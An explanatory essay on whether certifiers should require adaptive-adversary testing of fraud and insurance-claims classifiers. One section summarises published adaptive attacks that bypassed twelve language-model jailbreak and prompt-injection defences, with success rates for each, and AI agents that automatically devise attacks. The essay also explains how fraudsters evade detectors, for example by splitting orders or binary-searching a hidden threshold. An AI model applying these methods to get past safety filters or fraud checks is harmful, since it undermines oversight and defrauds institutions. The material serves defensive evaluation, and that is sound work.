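# Adaptive-adversary testing for the certification of fraud and claims classifiers in finance

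## What fraud and claims classifiers do and what certifying one would mean

A fraud classifier takes the details of a payment, a loan application or an insurance claim and returns a score for how likely the case is to be fraudulent. Banks and insurers build these classifiers with machine learning, using past cases whose outcomes they know. A fraudster whose payment fails can change the amount, the shop or the device and try again, and over many tries can work out roughly what gets through. In adaptive-adversary testing, testers imitate this by tuning their attacks to the particular system instead of running a list prepared in advance. It is an open question whether certifiers should require such a test.

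Estimates of how common these systems are vary with who is surveyed and what counts as use. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a worldwide survey run from Cambridge with the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund, found that 58% of industry respondents used AI for fraud detection, apparently counting pilots. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 33% of 118 UK firms already used AI to detect fraud and another 31% expected to within three years. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compiled surveys of American insurers in which 58% of car insurers and 65% of health insurers were using, planning to use or exploring AI for fraud detection. Both figures include insurers that were only exploring it, and the car insurance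 figure dates from 2021.

### A card payment

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026), which describes a system in production at Amazon, gives the example of someone trying to buy $500 shoes at three on a Monday morning. In an ordinary card payment, the shop sends a request over the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software collects the available data on the amount, the shop, the hour, the device and the card's recent history, and the classifier turns the data into a score, say 0.2. Many such classifiers are large sets of decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier trees. Firms often run several models at once. FraudFox, which works on the seller's side, combines the scores of several risk modules into one.

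To use a classifier's score, a firm sets a threshold and decides what to do when a score exceeds it. A bank, for example, lets a payment through if its score is below the threshold. If the score is above it, the bank can decline the payment, ask for an extra check such as a one-time code, or hold the payment for a human investigator. The classifier, its threshold and the action that follows a flag together make up a *detector*, and a fraudster has to get past the whole detector.

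Where should the threshold sit? Butler and colleagues work it out from costs, for a seller who can either pass an order or investigate it. Let v be the price, m the profit margin, d the share of the price that the seller loses on a fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. Passing an order with fraud probability s brings an expected profit of v·m·(1 − s) − v·d·s. Investigating it brings −c − f·(1 − s). Passing is the better choice as long as s stays below

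s* = 1 − (v·d − c) / (v·(m + d) + f).

With made-up but plausible numbers (a 10% margin, a 90% loss, $5 per investigation, $20 for customer annoyance), the threshold for investigating the $500 shoes is about 0.14, so an order with a score of 0.2 goes to an investigator. For a $50 order the threshold is about 0.43, so an order with the same score goes through. This calculation assumes the seller loses the margin on every honest order it investigates, which seems harsh. If the seller keeps the sale when the customer proves genuine, the threshold for the shoes drops to about 0.05. A bank would have different numbers but face the same trade-off.

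Thresholds well under 0.5 are normal in this field, partly because of cost. Another reason, given by Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, is that honest cases vastly outnumber frauds in the training data, so models tend to give every case a very low score and firms lower the threshold to compensate.

The last step is to record what the payment turned out to be, which is called its label. If the bank approved a payment the cardholder didn't make, she may notice it on her statement and dispute it, and the bank then labels it as fraud. If nobody disputes the payment, the bank usually treats it as legitimate.

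### A motor claim

An insurance claim follows the same route, but more slowly and with more documents. A driver reports a collision and sends photographs and a repair estimate. Insurers run several models at this point. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, lists analysis of accident images, estimates of the final settlement and fraud detection among the uses insurers reported. The fraud model might score the claim on the age of the policy, the damage in the photographs and any link to people or garages in earlier claims.

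If a claim gets a low score, the insurer pays quickly. A middling score may lead to a request for more documents or a visit from an assessor, and a high score may send the claim to a specialist investigator. The claimant and the insurer may exchange messages for weeks, and the claimant can revise the story during that time. The outcome often leaves it unclear whether there was fraud. The insurer may pay in full, pay a reduced sum or refuse, or the claimant may drop the claim. A court rarely finds that there was fraud.

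### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector flags 80% of the fraudulent payments (its *recall*) and 0.5% of the legitimate ones (its *false-positive rate*).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

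*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent, here 800 out of 5,795, or about 13.8%. So roughly six in seven of the customers this detector stops have done nothing wrong, even though it flags only one honest payment in two hundred. Fraud is so rare that even this small error rate produces far more false alarms than detected frauds.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is nearly useless here, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, higher than this one's 99.48%. Recall alone also misleads, since a bank can reach 100% by flagging everyone. Recall is informative only alongside the false-positive rate at which the bank achieved it.

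The harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. A one-time code delays an honest customer by a few seconds, but a stalled claim can leave a family with a hole in the roof. In a class action that Cole and colleagues describe, policyholders allege that State Farm's use of algorithms for fraud detection and claims processing led to discrimination against Black customers. The plaintiffs compared their treatment with that of a white neighbour who had similar roof damage.

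### Labels that come late or never

All the numbers in the table depend on knowing which payments were fraudulent, which the bank doesn't know when the payments are made. A cardholder has to notice the payment and dispute it, and the bank has to investigate, which can take weeks or months. Until then, the newest frauds are recorded as legitimate payments.

That delay hides evasion from the bank until the disputes come in. Suppose fraudsters find a way past the detector and recall falls from 80% to 40%. The number of flags drops from 5,795 to 5,395, about 7%, which could pass for a quiet week, and the false-positive rate does not change.

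Blocked payments are harder to label, because a payment that never went through leaves nothing to dispute. The bank can call the customer, but some customers don't answer, some pay with another card, and a fraudster who has taken over the phone number will confirm the purchase. If the bank labels every declined payment as fraud, it adds the detector's own guesses to the training data as if they were confirmed. Labels on completed orders have errors too. Butler and colleagues note that some orders marked as fraud are legitimate, and that the daily volume is far too large to sort by hand.

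Missing labels also make the detector look better than it is. If nobody ever reports 40 of the 200 frauds that it missed, the bank counts 960 frauds instead of 1,000 and measures recall at 83% instead of 80%. The problem is probably worse for insurers, because the owner of a stolen card will complain, while the only victim of a padded repair bill is the insurer that paid it without noticing. A bank or an insurer could investigate a random sample of the cases it passed, but in this portfolio investigators would have to check almost 5,000 passed payments to find one missed fraud.

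### Ways to attack a classifier

*Evasion* means changing a fraudulent case so that the detector passes it. Formally, Cartella and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a fraudulent transaction t that the model M flags and looks for a change p such that M classifies t + p as honest. With the thresholds above, a thief might split the $500 order into ten of $50, and each would pass at a score of 0.2 unless splitting the order raised the score. Butler and colleagues report that fraudsters "poke" around a system for holes, and that their orders then tend to cluster just below the threshold for investigation.

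*Poisoning* manipulates the training data instead. A fraudster who controls a set of cards and a small shop could use the cards to make undisputed payments to the shop for months, and the bank would record each one as legitimate. A model later trained on those records learns to classify similar payments as legitimate.

In *model extraction*, an attacker submits many cases to the model, records the responses and trains an imitation, or *surrogate*, on them. This brings in no money directly, but it lets a fraudster practise in private, with no declined payments to alert the bank. Extraction therefore matters for certification mostly as a step towards evasion.

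An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. An attacker with *white-box* access knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, while one with *black-box* access can only submit cases and observe the results. Many attackers fall between the two. Cartella and colleagues at Sony assumed an attacker who has the training data but not the design of the real model. They built a surrogate from the data and found changes that worked for every fraudulent transaction in their use case. Against a deployed production system, 13.6% of their attempts succeeded.

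The second figure seems more informative for a bank. If the same share of the 800 frauds that the example detector catches evaded it instead, recall would fall to about 69%. But few fraudsters have a copy of the training data, and the figure comes from only one system.

### Validation, examination and certification

Several kinds of check could apply to a detector, and people use the terms for them loosely. In *model validation*, a firm has staff who did not build the model, or hired consultants, test whether it is sound and fit for its use. These testers can see everything, but they answer to the same management as the developers. The Bank of England reports that, among UK firms that use AI, 88% monitor their models by measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and 72% by robustness and stability. Neither figure measures whether anyone tried to beat the models.

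In a *supervisory examination*, a regulator inspects the firm, and the detector is one item among many. American state regulators have been developing an AI Systems Evaluation Tool to help examiners learn how an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use and what data its systems take in. Twelve states were piloting the tool in March 2026, and the NAIC expected to adopt it at its autumn meeting. An examination can lead to questions or orders to the insurer, but it does not normally produce a public statement that a given model passed.

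*Conformity assessment* is the narrower task of checking a product against a written requirement and declaring whether it meets it. Under some laws, the manufacturer may do this itself. *Certification* is a formal statement by a body other than the developer that a system meets a stated requirement. For the example bank, the requirement might be "recall of at least 75% at a false-positive rate of no more than 0.5%". Validators would ask whether the detector suits this bank's customers, and an examiner would ask whether the bank's validation is adequate. A certifier would test a named version of the system against the requirement and sign the result.

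It is unclear what the certificate should cover, because a vendor may sell only the model while the bank chooses the threshold and the action. A certificate for the model alone would leave out the threshold and the action, which a fraudster also faces, and retraining would change the model itself.

No general certification regime for fraud classifiers appears to exist, so the debate is about whether to introduce adaptive testing as a requirement. Neither the American tool nor recent British policy amounts to such a regime. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that in October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed no new AI rules and told firms to apply the existing ones.

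The case for certificates rests largely on systems that firms buy from vendors. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey published that year by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Third-party products made up 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, and 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract for those products. Only around half reported periodic reviews of their systems, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). These figures cover AI of every kind, and fraud teams may well be more careful than average because they have more to lose. Still, a bank that buys its detector often has little beyond the seller's word for how it behaves under attack. A certificate would improve on that only if the certifier's test came reasonably close to what fraudsters do.

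## Fixed-attack tests and adaptive attacks

The easiest test for a certifier to run is a *fixed-attack test*. The certifier collects tricks that fraudsters have used before, applies each one to a set of known frauds and counts how many the detector still flags. The test is called fixed because the testers choose the attacks without regard to the detector they are testing. An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against a particular detector after that detector's design is settled. It must stay within a stated *threat model*, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, access, permitted changes and budget.

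Fixed lists of attacks are cheap to use, produce the same result in different laboratories, and let a bank compare vendors. But the resulting score is only an upper bound on protection, and people easily mistake it for a measure of the actual level.

### Why a fixed test gives only an upper bound

Take n test cases, x₁ to xₙ. Let C(x) be 1 if the detector classifies case x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An attack a turns a case x into an altered case a(x). Robustness against a fixed set A is the share of cases that the detector still classifies correctly after the best attack in A for each case:

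R(A) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [minimum of C(a(xᵢ)) over all a in A]

The formula takes the minimum because one successful attack is enough to lose the case. For worst-case robustness, let T(xᵢ) contain every version of case xᵢ that the threat model permits the attacker to submit, whether or not anyone has listed it:

R(T) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [minimum of C(x′) over all x′ in T(xᵢ)]

If the threat model permits every attack on the list, the listed versions of a case form a subset of T(xᵢ). Adding members to a set can lower its minimum but never raise it, so each term in the first sum is at least as large as the matching term in the second. Hence R(A) ≥ R(T).

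If all the test cases are frauds, R is recall under attack. Suppose the example bank's detector, which normally flags 80% of frauds, still flags 75% after the best listed attack. The certifier then knows that recall on those cases against a capable fraudster is at most 75%, but it could be as low as zero.

The inequality can fail if the list includes something a fraudster can't do, such as rewriting the cardholder's payment history. It also holds only when both sides are measured on the same test cases, since two samples of frauds can differ by chance. Adaptive tests also give only an upper bound, though usually a much closer one, because testers can try only a finite number of attacks. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that covers all of T, and such proofs exist only for some models and some kinds of change.

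### A defence that blocks every listed attack

In the earlier example, the seller's threshold for investigating an order depends on its price. Suppose a thief wants $500 of goods on a stolen card, and every order scores 0.2 whatever its size. The certifier's list holds three attacks, which split the purchase into five, ten or twenty equal orders on the same day. At first all three work, because the threshold for small orders is high. The vendor then adds a rule under which the seller looks at the day's orders together before shipping and investigates all of them if one card has placed five or more.

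| Orders | Threshold for each order | On the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of $500 | 0.14 | The original fraud | Score too high, investigated |
| 2 of $250 | 0.19 | No | Score too high, investigated |
| 3 of $167 | 0.22 | No | Shipped |
| 4 of $125 | 0.26 | No | Shipped |
| 5 of $100 | 0.29 | Yes | Too many orders, investigated |
| 10 of $50 | 0.43 | Yes | Too many orders, investigated |
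| 20 of $25 | 0.61 | Yes | Too many orders, investigated |

Robustness against the list is now 100%, but worst-case robustness is zero because any thief can place three or four orders. A tester who started at five orders and worked downwards would find this on the next attempt. The vendor could lower the limit to three orders, but it would then have to investigate more honest customers, and the thief could switch to using two cards. The vendor fixed the attacks it knew about, as any conscientious developer would, and nobody cheated. The fixes just happened to work better against the listed attacks than against fraud in general.

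Real detectors show similar gaps. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used a single family of attacks to train a model to detect images doctored to fool an image classifier. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, that family got past the detector about 57% of the time. Two closely related attacks that were not used in training did no better, but a fourth attack, which uses a different measure of the size of a change, succeeded almost 96% of the time. Part of the gap comes from a wider threat model, since the fourth attack can make changes that the others can't. The pattern reversed on another image collection, where the fourth attack succeeded 38% of the time, against 51% for the others. A tester who had run only the first three attacks could not have predicted either result.

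### Masked gradients

An attack algorithm has to choose how to change the inputs. For a neural network, it usually uses the *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how much a tiny change in each input would affect the output. The algorithm takes a small step in the direction that most helps the attacker, recalculates the gradient and repeats, perhaps thousands of times. If a step goes outside the permitted changes, the algorithm moves the case back to the nearest permitted version.

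Some defences hide the gradient that an attack algorithm follows without fixing the model's weakness, which researchers call *gradient masking*. Suppose a fraud model rounds its score to three decimal places. If a change of one cent moves the underlying score by 0.00001, the rounded score stays the same, so the measured gradient is zero, the algorithm stays where it started and the tester records no evasions. But a change of five dollars moves the score by 0.005, which still shows after rounding, so an attacker who takes bigger steps and compares the scores can immediately find the right direction.

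Many fraud detectors are sets of decision trees. A tree's score is flat almost everywhere and jumps at particular values, say between $99 and $100, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere, even though nobody intended this as a defence. A certifier who ran a standard gradient attack on such a model would see perfect robustness, whether or not other attacks could fool the model.

### How image researchers learned this

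Small changes to a picture, often too small to see, can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and for years they published defences against them that other researchers soon broke. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. The developers of all nine claimed that their defences could withstand a white-box attacker. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partially while staying within each paper's own threat model.

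The attackers found three causes of masking and a way around each. Some defences contained a step with no usable gradient, so the attackers ran the defence normally but calculated the gradient as if that step were a smooth function. Others added randomness, so the attackers averaged over many random draws. In the rest, long chains of calculation made the gradient vanish or explode, so the attackers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables.

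One defence encoded each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. The classifier kept 50% accuracy under its developers' best attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero with changes of the same size. The developers also reported 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from attacks that the developer generates against it during training. The new attack cut that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

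The developers' own results had contained a warning sign. An attacker who couldn't see inside the model had already reduced its accuracy to 67% using attacks borrowed from a different model. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can do anything a less informed one can, so an informed attack that does worse is malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a malfunctioning attack: random guessing finds attacks that the algorithm misses, allowing larger changes to the input doesn't make the attack more successful, or the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the changes.

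Their paper also gives the definition of an adaptive attack that later work builds on. The attacker constructs the attack after the defence is completely specified, uses knowledge of the defence, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the developer changes the defence after the test, the attacker has to start again from the new version, which is awkward for a detector that a bank retrains every few months.

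They also recommended keeping the best attack for each case, as R(A) above does, instead of reporting only the attack with the best average. Suppose two attacks each evade a detector on 30 of 100 frauds, with no overlap. Reporting either attack alone gives a robustness of 70%, while keeping the best attack for each fraud gives 40%.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from the main conferences and circumvented all of them, leaving most no more robust than a model with no defence.

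The developers had usually meant well, but they often reused an attack built against an earlier defence and called it adaptive. Others stopped too early, or gave the algorithm a goal that didn't match success. In one case, Tramèr and colleagues thought the developers had done everything right and expected the defence to hold. It paired a classifier with one detector for each class of picture, and a picture had to pass the detector for the class the classifier assigned. The developers' attack tried to fool all the detectors, though fooling that one was enough. When the attack targeted only that detector, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Accuracy for a second version of the defence fell only from 55% to 37%, so a circumvented defence isn't always useless.

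### Can anyone automate it?

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because for any given attack somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. The seller's rule about five orders is one such defence. If a certifier adopts a standard attack program, passing shows only that the detector stops that program. They also had some evidence from AutoAttack, the best automatic tool of the time. It had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it only partly succeeded where hand-made attacks succeeded completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious inputs, such as fraud detectors.

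The argument that no fixed tool can carry out adaptive attacks still holds, but it covers only programs that stay the same from one defence to the next. It doesn't rule out a machine that reads each defence and writes a new attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested AI agents on this task in *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025). One agent broke 75% of a set of defences rewritten as tidy exercises but only 13% of defences in their original research code, where the best result was 21%. Those figures are old for a measure of AI ability. *Claudini* (2026) reports that, a year later, AI agents were devising attack algorithms that outperformed more than thirty existing ones. The claim that adaptive attacks need a human therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2020.

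### Twelve language-model defences

The problem returned with language models. Developers try to prevent *jailbreaks*, in which a user persuades the model to give forbidden help, and *prompt injections*, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads. By 2025 many developers were testing these defences with fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked each of twelve published defences adaptively.

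They distinguished three levels of access: white-box, black-box with scores visible, and black-box with only the final output visible. A thief who learns only whether a payment went through has roughly the third level of access.

All the attacks repeated the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring them and using the most promising to improve the next round. The team drew on four families of attack, choosing for each defence the methods that seemed most likely to work. Gradient methods follow the gradient as in image attacks, and the team found them unreliable on text. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. In search methods, a language model rewrites the best attempts generation after generation, here for up to 800 attempts per scenario. The fourth family was human attacks, gathered through an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000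 in prizes.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the model's prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | About 95% or more for each |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tried, 96% |
| Filters inputs or outputs with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
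| Checks a secret the attacker shouldn't know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed in every case, 95% |

Most of the twelve defenses originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The best-known increase, for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, is from about 1% under a ready-made attack to over 95% under adaptive attack. The increase is real, but the 1% is the lowest of several fixed-test figures. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same ready-made attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against Prompt Sandwiching. The fixed test alone therefore gave reason to doubt both defenses on that model.

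The filters most resemble a fraud detector, since each is a classifier that scores an input and blocks it above a threshold. The attackers in these runs could see the filter's confidence score, which a bank would not normally reveal to a fraudster. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would last if the filter were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate, but they didn't test this.

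MELON runs the model twice and compares the results, and it depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run. On one model, secrecy helped only a little, as attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't know how MELON worked and 95% of the time when they had read the paper.

In the contest, the human participants together broke every scenario, including the 29 that the search method also attacked. The search broke 69% of those 29. This comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one participant broke it, while the search had a single run. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

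With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of contest entries succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON still failed by the contest's scoring, but the lower success rate per attempt might matter to a thief who loses a stolen card with every failed attempt.

A few combinations of model and defence partly resisted the attacks. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, 75% of the time with no added defence and 47% of the time with Spotlighting. The team believed that a bigger search budget would raise this figure, which is plausible but unproven. They also left out defences that fix the plan of action before the model reads any untrusted material, because their attacks were bound to fail against those in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, but their absence means the twelve defences in the study are not a representative sample of what a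 developer could build.

### What later tests found

Results from 2026 mostly agree that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but differ on how much more. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two on a range of defences. Taking the most successful attack against each defence, average success rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on one small model, and by 11.5 percentage points on another. These gaps are much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found, perhaps because the attacks were weaker or the models were different. The averages are not enough to tell which.

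Some defences have withstood adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that survived used ordinary program code to check the model's answers before the user saw them, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A bank's hard daily limit on transfers is a similar safeguard because it caps the loss whatever the fraud score is.

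*AttriGuard* (2026) reports that an attack adapted from the 2025 study, with 200 attempts per case, succeeded only 6.56% of the time on one model and 9.84% on another, and that more attempts didn't help. This may be a real advance, but the developers attacked their own defence, as did most of the thirteen teams of 2020. For defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test protocol and says that nobody yet knows whether they withstand a strong adaptive attack.

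*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides the most useful result for a certifier because it held the defence constant and varied the attacker. Four AI models each attacked Gemini 4 Argon over 100 scenarios. With 150 attempts per scenario, the three weaker attackers broke none and the strongest broke 13%. The strongest broke 34% when it had up to 320 attempts. Three of the four adaptive tests therefore measured 100% robustness, which the fourth showed was too high. The researchers had turned off the protections outside the model and used mostly harmless goals, so these are not failure rates for the product. They do show that the word "adaptive" on a certificate means little without a description of the attacker.

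### Borderline cases

A tester might download a standard optimisation program and, without modifying it, run it on a detector. Each altered case depends on the detector's responses, so in a sense the program tunes its attack and meets the definition of adaptive. But nobody has examined the detector, and if its gradients are masked, the program makes no progress. Nasr and colleagues don't count such runs as adaptive. It seems reasonable to accept one only when the testers have shown that the program works on this detector, for instance by removing all limits on the changes and checking that it then evades detection nearly every time. Otherwise, a certifier could buy one program, run it on every product and call the results adaptive.

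Even a very large library of attacks is a fixed set if the testers chose it without looking at the detector. Its size lowers the upper bound but doesn't make the test adaptive. Even if every attack in the library was once adaptive, it stopped being so when somebody saved it to replay against the next system. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time when replayed on recent Gemini models, although their own attacker broke models in the same family.

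The exception is a threat model that permits so few changes that a list can cover them all, which makes R(A) equal to R(T). A list of every split from one order to twenty would have covered all the seller's options. A payment with ten fields and twenty possible values in each has about ten trillion versions, so the exception won't often apply.

An attacker who keeps trying without learning anything isn't adaptive but can still succeed. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 used randomness, and it misclassified ordinary pictures 5% to 10% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker could keep submitting the same picture until it got through. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 64%. Claims handling also involves randomness, because a claimant who resubmits a padded repair bill may get a more lenient assessor. The test should therefore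 include plain repetition, even though it falls outside the definition of an adaptive attack, because the threat model permits it and a real fraudster will think of it.

### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

Researchers in this tradition assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, although a bank might reasonably object that its fraudsters have only some stolen cards and a laptop. Nasr and colleagues answer that they want to know whether a defence works, not how much trouble it is to break. They don't regard a defence that can be broken in a day on rented machines as secure in the way that good encryption is, because breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can muster. Athalye and colleagues similarly argue that if two defences are equally easy to fool, but an attack takes one second on the first and ten seconds on the second, the second is no more robust.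 Developers who can limit the attacker's computing power are also tempted to choose a limit that their defence happens to survive.

This is convincing about computing power, which is cheap and which a fraudster can use in private, but less so about attempts. In most of these experiments an attempt costs almost nothing, whereas a failed payment can lose the thief a card and a failed claim can lead to an investigation. Fraud is also a business, so the harm depends on how much is stolen. A single $500 loss is a small failure for a bank, whereas a language model that gives away a dangerous secret even once has failed completely.

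As a hypothetical example, suppose a stolen card costs $20, a successful purchase brings in $500, and each attempt uses up one card. If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, the thief expects 500p − 20 dollars per attempt, which is a loss whenever p is below 4%. A detector that passes 3% of these attempts would count as broken in a contest where one success is enough, but it would still make the fraud unprofitable for this thief.

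The weak assumption in that calculation is independence, because a thief who finds a trick will use it again. Suppose the search takes 100 cards, or $2,000, and the trick then works on ten more cards before the bank notices. Those ten bring in $4,800 after the cost of the cards, which more than covers the cost of the search. A gang can also share that cost, or do most of the search offline on a surrogate model. It therefore makes sense to test a fraud detector with realistic limits on the number of live attempts and on what the attacker can see, but no limit on computing power or skill. The limit on attempts has to cover the whole gang, because counting card by card would make it far too low.

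## What attackers learn from a detector's outputs

A fraudster who tries to get past a detector sees some of its effects, such as a declined payment, a request for a verification code, or a letter from the insurer asking for a receipt. A *feedback channel* is anything an attacker can observe that depends on the detector's output. An attacker who learns more from each attempt needs fewer attempts to get through, so a test that gives its attacker more informative feedback than real fraudsters get will understate the detector's protection.

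### Channels in payments and claims

Firms differ, but these are the usual channels and roughly what each offers.

| Channel | What it reveals | How soon | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or decline | One yes-or-no answer about one case | Seconds for a payment, weeks for a claim | Possible loss of the card or account, or an investigation |
| Response code | Whether the refusal came from the fraud check or from something else, such as lack of funds | Seconds | Nothing beyond the attempt |
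| Extra check, such as a one-time code | That the score fell between "pass" and "decline" | Seconds | Little, if the attacker gives up at that point |
| Delay | A hint that a person is looking at the case | Hours to weeks | Time, and more scrutiny |
| Request for documents | Which part of the story raised doubts | Days to weeks | A forged document, which is new evidence |
| Stated reasons | Which facts counted against the case | Days to weeks | Little |
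| Insider | Thresholds, rules, perhaps the model | At once | A bribe and the risk of exposure |
| Vendor product that the attacker can also buy | How the model behaves in general | At once after purchase | The price, and any checks on buyers |

A decline doesn't reliably reveal a high fraud score, because payments fail for many reasons. A thief who can't tell a high score from an empty account wastes some attempts, but a distinct response code for fraud lets the thief tell them apart. The extra check may be more useful to the thief than a decline, because the thief learns from it that the score is getting high before the bank blocks the card.

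An attacker who buys a copy of the product can practise evading it in private as often as they like. The bank's thresholds and training data may differ from those in the copy, so an evasion that works on the copy may fail against the bank's detector.

Ordinary customer channels don't reveal the score itself. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) notes that attacks that use scores are generally stronger than those limited to verdicts. With scores, an attacker can make a small random change, keep it if the score falls, and try another. If the attacker sees only verdicts, a change that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3 looks the same as one that does nothing, unless the score crosses the threshold.

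### Finding one hidden threshold

An attacker who sees only a detector's verdicts can still find its threshold. Suppose a simplified detector looks at a single number from 1 to 1,024 and flags every case at or above a hidden threshold, which could be any value in that range. The attacker submits 512. If the detector flags it, the threshold is at most 512, and if not, it is at least 513, so 512 candidates remain either way. Testing the remaining range in the same way halves the candidates each time, and ten truthful answers identify the threshold. No method can guarantee this with nine, because nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible combinations.

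An attacker rarely needs to know the exact threshold. Four answers narrow it to a range of 64 values, and an attacker who then stays just below that range gives up at most 63 units.

Suppose an attacker's search takes ten attempts when the detector's answers are reliable, but each answer is now wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. All ten answers are then right only 35% of the time, and a single wrong one sends the search to the wrong place. If the attacker asks each question five times and goes with the majority, the search takes 50 attempts and succeeds about 92% of the time. Better methods need fewer attempts, and the theoretical minimum for a reliable search is around 19 on average. This much noise therefore makes the search two to five times longer. Repeating a question doesn't help if the detector always gives the same wrong answer to the same case.

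If an insurer takes six weeks to answer each claim, an attacker who needs ten answers in a row to find one value among 1,024 must wait 60 weeks. A gang that can file 31 claims at once needs only two rounds, or 12 weeks and 62 claims. The first 31 answers divide the 1,024 values into 32 groups of 32 and show which group to search, and the next 31 pick out the value. Delay therefore mostly forces attackers to use more accounts, which is a real obstacle for one dishonest claimant and less of one for a gang.

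**Cost per attempt.** In the ten-step search, the detector flags about half the submissions. If each flag costs the thief a $20 card, finding the threshold costs about $100. A claimant, however, may face an investigation after the first flag. The number of attempts needed in the worst case depends heavily on how many flags the attacker can afford:

| Flags the attacker can afford | Attempts needed to find the threshold |
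|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 1 | 1,023 |

If an attacker can be flagged only once, the only safe method is to start at 1 and raise the value by 1 each time. An attacker who can be flagged twice can raise it in steps of 45, 44, 43 and so on until the first flag, then return to the last value that passed and go up by 1 from there.

Raising the consequences of a flag therefore slows this attacker far more than the 10% noise did. But the calculation overstates the defender's advantage, because each attempt that passes is a successful fraud, if a small one, so a patient attacker may earn money while searching. And if the flags fall on different accounts and nobody connects them, the gang can absorb as many flags as it has accounts.

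### Detectors with many inputs

Real detectors use dozens or hundreds of inputs. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) set out the basic theory of searching them. They asked how many yes-or-no queries an attacker needs to find a good disguise. Their attacker only needs a case that passes and serves the attacker nearly as well as the best case that would pass, and doesn't try to reconstruct the whole classifier.

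A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and flags the case if the total exceeds a threshold. An attacker who has one case that the classifier flags and one that it passes can change the first towards the second, one input at a time, until the verdict flips. The last input changed must therefore affect the total. By searching over values of that input, the attacker finds the edge of the flagged region. The attacker then varies each of the other inputs until the verdict flips, which gives its weight relative to the first. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the length of the numbers involved. If the cost of disguising a case is a weighted sum of the changes, the cheapest disguise alters only the input with the most weight per dollar.

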